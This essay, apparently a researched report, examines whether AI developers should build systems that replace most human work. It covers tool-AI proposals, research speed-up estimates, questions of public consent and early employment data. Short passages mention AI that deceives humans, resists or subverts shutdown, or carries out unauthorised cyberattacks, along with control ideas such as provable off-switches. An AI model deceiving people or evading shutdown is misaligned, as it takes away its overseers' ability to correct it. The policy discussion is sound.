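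Steering may work only for a while. In a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering first rise as technology devalues labour, but fall beyond a critical threshold, after which governments should rely more on redistribution. For example, if a clerk does a task for $30 and AI does it for $25, a tax of a little over $5 keeps her employed, and society gives up only $5. If AI does it for $1, the tax has to exceed $29. Letting AI do the task and giving the clerk most of the $29 saved would then leave everyone better off, provided she actually received the money. Korinek says that steering allows time to build the institutions for redistribution, much as Amodei says of his own remedies.

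### Aguirre's tool AI

Aguirre proposes the strictest limits. He would forbid systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and capability. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, he calls all other systems "Tool AI". Developers could still build a narrow system that far exceeds people at chess or chemistry, or a knowledgeable general system that answers questions but doesn't act. They could also combine such systems into a larger one that people can monitor.

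When a tool acts on its own, he wants a numerical guarantee, such as the probability that it will exceed its limits, and a reason to believe that number. The ideal would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can now prove such things only for quite short programs, but he hopes AI will help them do it for longer ones.

Private companies would pay for most tools and sell them as they do now. Governments would fund what Aguirre calls an Apollo project to develop security mechanisms for AI chips, ways to prove software is safe, and AI for science. They would also have to enforce legal caps on computing power and strict liability for the makers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems. In May 2026, he discussed a newer essay series about purpose-built tools on the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not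 AI Replacements* (2026).

He claims that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that new medicines would be of little use if AI caused a global conflict or the collapse of society. If AGI offers some benefit that tools can't, he thinks people can build it later, once they know how to do so safely. Humanity as a whole would still get that benefit, but patients who die before then would not.

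Aguirre expects far fewer jobs to disappear entirely with tool AI than with AGI, but he still considers "huge labor displacement" probable over a period of years. He therefore also wants a universal basic income or universal basic assets, and higher rewards for work that is hard to automate.

### What general and autonomous systems add

The developers' best reply is that the benefits depend on the properties critics want to limit. A researcher who wants to know why a drug harms some patients may need chemistry, genetics, statistics and thousands of old papers. A general system can learn from all of them and apply what it learns in one field to another. Even an apparently narrow task can require broad knowledge of the world. Aguirre himself gives the example of self-driving cars, which are not safe enough without it. He suggests spending perhaps half of a computing budget on general training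 and the rest on one specialised skill.

Autonomy removes a different limit, the time people spend directing and checking the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit growth more than a shortage of intelligence. They expect companies to be tempted to use unchecked work, because checking it costs more than producing it, and conclude that society should invest in checking. A developer could equally conclude that computers should do the checking wherever they can. Catalini, Hui and Wu also warn that automating junior work destroys the training that produces experts. This is also a problem for tool AI and pro-worker AI, which both need experts to supervise or use the tools.

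The developers' argument that critics find hardest to answer is that a tool good enough to help with everything could nearly replace the person it helps. If an assistant can tell an accountant how to do every step of her job, her employer may let it carry out the steps. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable and general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. But poor planning would also make an assistant less useful for designing an experiment.

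### How much faster research could go

How much autonomy is worth depends partly on how much of a project consists of thinking. Amdahl's law, which also limits how much work a lawyer can do with AI, gives a rough estimate. If *p* is the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Suppose thinking takes up half the time of a research project, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The other half, such as growing cells and waiting for patients to respond, takes as long as before. The whole project then runs 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, times as fast.

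If a person has to check all of the AI's thinking, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work herself, the speed-up *s* can't be higher than 10. In the table, a tenfold speed-up therefore represents a supervised tool, and a hundredfold speed-up represents an autonomous system.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
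|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the first row, a ten-year project takes five and a half years with the tool and about five years with the autonomous system. This favours the critics, because most of the time saved comes without autonomy. The remaining five months still matter. If the project produces the treatment from the earlier example, which saves 4,500 lives a year, finishing five months later would mean about 2,000 more deaths.

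In the last row, a ten-year project takes 13 months with the tool and about ten weeks with the autonomous system. Autonomy therefore helps most in fields such as mathematics, where almost all of the work is thinking. It helps much less in medicine, although the developers put health first among the benefits they promise.

To make biology ten times faster, as Amodei hopes, AI must speed up at least 90 percent of the work, even if its thinking takes no time. If robots and faster experiments make that possible, as he expects, the share of work AI can speed up (*p*) rises and autonomy becomes more valuable.

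The formula also leaves out the benefit of choosing better drugs to test. Suppose nine in ten candidate drugs fail in trials, and using AI to choose candidates cuts that to five in ten. The same number of trials then produces five times as many drugs, even though each trial takes just as long. Choosing that well may require a general system that can model the whole body, or better narrow systems may be enough.

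### What the results so far suggest about autonomy

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that narrow systems could bring the same benefits. Aguirre notes that it used about one hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. AlphaFold also didn't need to plan or choose its own goals. But it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and few problems have such good data. People also have to turn its predictions into drugs, which takes years.

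There is also good evidence for supervised AI in medicine. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI found 73.8 percent. Using AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but this could be due to chance.

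These patients benefited from AI that was not AGI, and people remained involved. But interim results had shown that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent (ecancer, 2026). Hospitals would have to screen almost 80 percent more women to keep the radiologists' reading hours the same. The trial supports the claim that supervised tools can improve health, but not the hope that they will leave the amount of human work unchanged.

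Other medical results make the doctor's role less certain. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that Microsoft AI's system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. Given that gap, a doctor who often overruled the system would probably make the results worse. She might still help by examining the patient or noticing that the system had the wrong information, and a centaur evaluation could measure how much.

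The strongest evidence for autonomy comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

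The agents worked about 880,000 hours in total. If a person had spent one minute checking each of those hours, it would have taken about 14,700 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. To finish the checking within the same 88 hours, OpenAI would have needed 167 people working without a break. The agents did not need them because a computer can check a mathematical proof. No computer can check a new drug's safety in the same way, so the result is weaker evidence about medicine.

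People may also have contributed more to the proof than the number of agents suggests. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. This result is stronger because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. They relied heavily on AI, but people took part in the research. Autonomy may have made the first proof faster, but people working with AI went further on the same problem within eleven weeks.

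A Google DeepMind result from December 2026 falls between tool AI and full autonomy. A team of AI agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents and that a computer checked the main theorems. Very capable AI can therefore produce new mathematics under a person's direction, though it's unclear how much the agents would have achieved without him.

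This example supports Aguirre's proposal less than it supports human supervision in general. The agents used an internal version of Gemini 4, a general model that is among the most powerful in the world. Limits on computing power might have prevented Google DeepMind from training it. The company also wouldn't need a new kind of model to let the same agents work without Pagano, although they might get less done.

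## Who has the right to decide

Even if AGI brought every benefit its developers hope for, they would have built it without asking the people whose jobs it took. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the writer Émile Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people", despite their talk of respecting democracy.

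This objection doesn't depend on how much harm the technology does. A surgeon who operates on a patient without permission wrongs him even if the operation succeeds. Similarly, people who lose their jobs could receive generous payments and still complain that nobody had asked them.

### A ban until the public agrees

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Early supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

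Anthony Aguirre, who proposes tool AI, also runs the institute. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

Under the second condition, even a system that every scientist considered safe would need public support. The statement leaves open how people would express that support. A referendum, an act of Congress and an opinion poll could produce different answers, and Americans could disagree with the rest of the world.

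The statement also covers only AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that did 80 percent of office jobs as well as an average employee would fall far short of that, so under the statement a company could sell it without anyone's agreement. Yet the first danger listed in its preface is "human economic obsolescence".

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

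OpenAI is a special case because it began as a charity and the public has a legal claim on it. In April 2025, legal experts, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees explained that claim in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The signatories start from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and not "the private gain of any person". Building AGI is only a means to that purpose. They quote Greg Brockman, the company's president, who said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well. If building it would leave most people worse off, the directors would have a duty not to build it, whatever that cost investors.

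OpenAI was then planning to move control from the non-profit to a public benefit corporation. The signatories objected that the attorneys general could enforce a charity's duty to the public, but only shareholders could sue the new company's directors over how they balanced profit and public benefit. They also opposed Altman's plan with his own words from 2017: "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole."

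OpenAI restructured later that year, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The signatories largely got what they wanted on this central point. Other safeguards on their list look weaker. They wanted the non-profit to own AGI and Microsoft to have no rights to it, but Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI. They also asked about the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI. Altman's 2026 principles omit that promise.

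Even a perfectly enforced duty to benefit people would not give them a say in what is done for them. A guardian must act in a child's interest but can overrule the child. OpenAI's directors could sincerely conclude that humanity would be better off if machines did most jobs, and a bookkeeper who disagreed would have no vote on it.

### The Pope's limit on replacing workers

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as a plea for guardrails that would improve conditions for workers and limit technology companies' power over computing resources. According to the summary in Commbox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, the Pope welcomes machines that free people from burdensome or repetitive work, but says technology must not cause unemployment for the sake of lower costs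 and higher profits.

His limit depends on the dignity of work, so a majority vote could not remove it. It would be wrong for a company to replace 50 clerks only to raise its profits, even if most voters approved. The rule is harder to apply when motives are mixed, as when a hospital automates its billing department to save money and spends the savings on nurses.

Leo also thinks the "invisible hand" of the market is no longer enough by itself, and suspects that a few people have too much influence over regulation. *Vatican’s AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, asks why markets under the rule of law, or national rules for particular problems, would not be enough to protect the common good. That is a reasonable challenge to new global institutions, but a weaker answer to the clerks, because national law generally lets employers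 replace people to save money.

### What the polls asked

Surveys give some idea of what people would say if asked. The Future of Life Institute released an American poll with its statement, and campaigners published another in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute published a third shortly before the November 2026 elections.

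| Poll | Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development | 5% |
| October 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% |
| October 2025 | Support for robust regulation | 73% |
| March 2026 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
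| March 2026 | Operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly | 83% |
| Autumn 2026 | Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact | 53% |

The wording of the first two rows comes from *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post about the launch. Hardin's announcement omits the number of people surveyed and the exact questions. It quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, but the other 95 percent would include anyone who was undecided or wanted fast development with a few rules.

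The March result is more informative because it separates the 9 percent who disagreed from the 22 percent who neither agreed nor disagreed. Still, people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and few would object to a demand for safety. Another March question asked whether AI must not be designed to copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and 76 percent agreed. Because the question combined four demands, someone who worried only about the weapons would probably have agreed too.

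None of the positions in the table mentions jobs. A nurse could want a ban because she fears extinction, yet be glad if AI took over her paperwork. An accountant could think AI is safe and still not want anyone to build a system that does his job. To find out whether people accept the developers' goal, a pollster would have to ask whether companies should build AI that can do most paid work, and ask again after describing both the hoped-for cures and the possible loss of wages.

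ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but its popularity doesn't show that the public consents to the development of systems that could replace most human work. People can like a product and still oppose what its maker plans next.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to take the decision away from the companies. On 3 September 2026, Sanders argued in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", not a handful of technology oligarchs. Sanders and Casar presented the full bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September.

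Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would permanently prohibit two kinds of AI system, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first is AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and the second is AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first of these definitions is much closer to what OpenAI and Google DeepMind call AGI than to the usual meaning of superintelligence. An earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. The bill could therefore outlaw what several developers say they are trying to build.

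It would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Another is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which is what OpenAI wants from its automated researcher. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would ban AI that already exists.

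Work on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train would stop at once. It could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department and its approval before each release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties would cover both reckless and intentional violations.

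Cappelletti (2026) considered Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would address only AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

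Some people who want stricter rules oppose a full ban on superintelligence. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, favours a new agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The Statement on Superintelligence would let the public agree to the technology later, while under the bill, Americans who changed their minds would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban.

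An act of Congress would be a much better sign of consent than a company's own decision. But the sponsors' summary of Sanders' bill deals with dangers such as AI that subverts shutdown commands or carries out unauthorised cyberattacks, and doesn't mention jobs. If a system stayed below the bill's limits and passed every safety review, its developer could sell it to replace accountants. Another bill, which Sanders proposed in June, comes closer to addressing livelihoods. It would create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

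### "No one. Honestly, no one."

Amodei concedes the critics' main point. On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When interviewer Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Deeply Uncomfortable' With Unelected Tech Elites Shaping AI*).

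The reply is honest, but it gives him no right to make the decisions. His better answer is that he has asked governments to make some of them. In June 2026 he wanted governments to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, which would limit Anthropic's freedom. But he gave weapons as an example of such a risk, not unemployment, so a government with that power could not block a model for replacing half of all paralegals.

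OpenAI has called for democratic decisions since at least 2023, when it wrote in its post on governing superintelligence that people around the world should set the limits for AI systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how. In his April 2026 principles, Altman wrote that key decisions should come from democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". He still named no process and didn't say which decisions he considered key.

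Altman also promises to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible so that a few companies don't hold all the power. Access does give people some power. A tenant with a good AI system may be able to challenge an eviction that she couldn't have fought alone. But access doesn't let her decide whether OpenAI builds an automated researcher.

### Whether customers have already agreed

Some defenders of the industry think people have consented by using AI. One Slashdot reader answered Amodei's unease with "It's called Capitalism". The best version of this argument is that nobody has to buy a chatbot, and that companies that build things people don't want go bankrupt. Millions of purchases may even be a better guide to what people want than an election, in which voters choose between two or three candidates on dozens of issues at once.

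But people may buy a product they wish didn't exist. Suppose ten freelance translators each earn $50,000 a year. If one of them starts using AI, she works faster and earns $80,000, while the other nine share the remaining $420,000 and earn about $46,700 each. Once all ten use it, prices fall and each earns $35,000. Anyone who gave it up alone would earn only $10,000, so all ten keep paying for AI even though they were better off before any of them used it.

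Users can also find it hard to leave one company's AI system for another. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that they can't take the history and corrections they have built up to a rival. The same company trains the model, owns the infrastructure and can change the rules on its own. Someone who accepted the terms two years ago may stay even if they now dislike them.

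The argument that people consent to AI by using it is weakest for those who never bought it. If a hotel chain replaces its telephone staff with AI, the chain and the developer have agreed to the deal, and perhaps the guests who call have too, but the workers who were replaced have not.

Defenders can reply that trade has always caused some people losses they didn't agree to. When a new bakery takes an old one's customers, hardly anyone thinks the new baker should have asked permission. If everyone who might lose money from an invention could veto it, there would be very few inventions.

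This is a good reply as long as the loser can find other work. The old baker can work for the new one or learn another trade, and she buys cheaper goods because other businesses also compete. If AI could do most paid work, it might also take the jobs the man from the hotel could have moved to. People usually accept some losses because they can expect to share in the gains, but that bargain would then no longer hold for him.

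This gives him a claim to a say in the rules, though not necessarily a veto, and for most people having a say means voting for the government that makes them. Developers can point out that elected governments could restrict AI and have mostly chosen not to. President Trump, for example, has resisted tighter oversight and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". But a call-centre worker in Manila who may lose her job to the same product can't vote in American elections, so their results can't count as her consent.

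### Public processes and their power

Developers have tried consulting the public. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a test model. Both projects dealt with how AI should behave, not with whether to build systems that could replace most workers.

| Process | Status | Power over the replacement of workers |
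|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's democratic experiments | Ran in 2023 | None, since the results did not bind the company |
| Anthropic's public consultation | Ran in 2023 | None, since it covered only a model's behaviour |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | In office | Can enforce the OpenAI charity's purpose, but have no general power over automation |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill | Could refuse to approve a system, mainly on safety grounds |

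California also has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement it faster.

Anthropic's economic framework comes nearest to giving voters a say over jobs, because under it the company would support legal limits on replacing workers if unemployment reached about 10 percent. The American labour force is roughly 170 million people, so almost ten million more would be out of work by then than when Anthropic published the framework.

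## How far AI has replaced workers so far

AI could take over a lot of work long before unemployment reached 10 percent. A company that needs fewer junior analysts can hire fewer, and a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead doesn't count as unemployed. Tests of what AI systems can do, records of how people use them, and data on who gets hired are better evidence than the unemployment rate.

### Tests built from paid work

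OpenAI defined AGI by economically valuable work, and has since published a test of such work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The test covers 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on a computer, such as editing and compliance, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the test's 1,320 tasks, modelling them on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and ends in a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing.

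To score a model, an expert compares its work with that of a professional in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model scored about 74 percent, so experts preferred the professional's work in about a quarter of comparisons.

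This doesn't mean that AI could do three-quarters of these people's jobs. The test's instructions contain everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what her boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. The test also leaves out conversations with colleagues, private company software and physical work.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and scores it on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. In September, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would lose about 56 percent of comparisons with Sol. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, which may be why its work was worse. On a harder test, with projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra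 scored about 90 points above Sol.

Elo scores compare models only with each other, so they can't show how close a model is to replacing people. Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning about professional documents is more useful for that. Astra met every requirement on 31 percent of attempts. On the other 69 percent, someone would have had to find and fix at least one fault.

### Why whole projects are harder

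*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including video games, product designs, animations and architectural plans. Each agent received the client's brief and files. People then judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on only 2.5 percent of projects, although the best model was already close to the experts on GDPval.

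Much of the difference may come from the length of the projects. A client who orders an animation won't accept it if the sound is missing, however good the pictures are. If a project has *n* parts and an agent gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of completing the project is

*q*ⁿ.

If a project has ten parts and an agent has a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each, it completes about 3 percent of such projects. At 95 percent, it completes about 60 percent. A fairly modest improvement on each part can therefore take an agent from almost useless to a serious competitor, so a score from October 2025 is a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026.

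In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents in its own laboratory completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October, compared with 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

An agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher *h* hours, checking the agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends an average of

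*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

hours on it. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to check, a 46 percent success rate brings this down to about two hours and seven minutes. A 25 percent success rate saves her only 15 minutes, while a 79 percent rate saves almost two hours. She is still needed in every case, but a laboratory that wanted no more research than before would need fewer people like her.

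OpenAI seems to be using AI more to expand its research than to save on researchers' wages. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over to AI, so it doesn't mean that AI does almost half of OpenAI's research.

### What people ask Claude to do

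Even if an AI system can do a job, people may still use it mostly for help with their own work. Anthropic studies this in its Economic Index by having Claude match a sample of its own conversations to the US government's list of the tasks in each occupation. The February 2026 sample covered one million conversations, according to The Decoder, and coding was the most common use, at 35 percent.

The index then classifies each conversation as automation or augmentation, based on how the person and the model shared the work. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands over a whole task, or does little more than report errors until the result works. It counts as augmentation if the person and the model revise something together, or if the person asks for an explanation or for comments on her own work.

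Consumers' conversations with Claude are split almost evenly between augmentation and automation. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53 percent of them in February, up from 52 percent the previous November. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software automate more, and Anthropic classified 77 percent of this use as automation in its September 2025 report. PPC Land says the automated share fell sharply by February, but attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) described only a slight rise in augmentation among both groups. The 77 percent figure is therefore out of date, but the February data are only weak evidence that businesses had begun to use Claude more collaboratively.

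The labels are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. If a shop owner works through a contract with Claude clause by clause, that counts as augmentation, even if she would otherwise have paid a lawyer. A lawyer who tells Claude to write the whole contract may keep her job and take on more clients, but her use still counts as automation.

The index covers only one company's models, and Claude may not complete a long task that it attempts. In its January report, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer. After allowing for such failures, Anthropic judged Claude proficient in large parts of some jobs, including data entry.

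Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside conversations, and began to survey users. According to Enterprise DNA, roughly half of about 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. Claude users probably find it more useful than the average worker does. The survey also left out people who had lost work to Claude but did not use it themselves, such as a translator whose clients had switched to it.

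### What each explanation predicts

Employment data are better evidence of how far AI has replaced workers, but other things have also affected office jobs. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, and American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each of these possible causes, including AI, should affect employment differently.

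| Evidence | If AI mainly assists people | If AI mainly replaces people | If interest rates or over-hiring are to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in occupations exposed to AI | Keep pace with other jobs | Fall further behind as AI improves | Fall behind, then level off or recover |
| Where jobs disappear | No link to how people use AI | Where people hand over whole tasks | Where companies borrowed or hired the most |
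| Output per hour | Rises | Rises | Rises if companies shed spare staff |
| Workers' share of national income | Roughly steady | Falls | No lasting change |

Output per hour can rise in all three cases, so higher productivity alone can't settle the argument.

### The missing office jobs

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate comes from a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there would be about 33.4 million such jobs if the old trend had continued, but there are 31.9 million. The researchers attribute the gap to companies hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

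The size of such a gap depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, covers a different group of jobs, in industries such as finance, information and business services. These jobs grew by 1.9 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. Extending that rate past 2019 gives a gap of about 3 million jobs, or 8 percent. Assuming growth of only 0.9 percent a year after 2019 reduces the gap to about half a million.

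White-collar employment has fallen outright, by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. But the decline began too early for AI to have caused all of it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts the employment peak in the main white-collar industries in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Hardly any employer could have replaced staff with it by then. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

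Their evidence on job advertisements points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when technology companies may have hired unusually many beginners.

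### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records allow a better test because they show each worker's age and occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

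They found no sign of mass displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had employed before, they now employed 89. They would have employed 110 if they had grown as fast as the others, so the shortfall was 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

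Firms created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, much like young workers in other occupations. Someone who can't get hired may be worse off than someone who loses a job, because she has no experience to offer employers, but layoff counts don't include her.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018.

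| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, though the measure may not fully capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Leaving out technology firms also made little difference, so the end of the technology hiring boom can't be the main cause. The role of remote work is more disputed. The researchers note that Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much more of the link between AI and hiring.

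Education is the most serious rival explanation, because adjusting for it cuts the gap in half. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, and most of the exposed occupations employ many graduates. But AI may also hurt graduates because it can supply the knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

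The pandemic explains some of the earlier movement. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and then declined, but by November 2022 they were roughly back to their 2018–19 position. If employers had only been correcting earlier over-hiring, the decline should have stopped then. It continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had started to fall.

The most direct evidence that AI replaces young workers comes from combining the payroll records with Anthropic's index. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users handed tasks over to Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth. Collaborative use had no clear link to young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher growth for workers in their forties. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this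 pattern, but the index's labels are imprecise.

The 19 percent shortfall probably doesn't apply to the whole country, because ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. In a national government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations in 2024 was only 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's records for the same period. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say their results describe what happened without proving that AI caused it. Even the full 19 percent, which covers only young workers in exposed jobs, is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs that Amodei warned about.

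Similar signs have appeared in other countries. 이 (2026) reports in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* that the bank Goldman Sachs found that industries more exposed to AI automation had added jobs more slowly since late 2022. The effect was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States.

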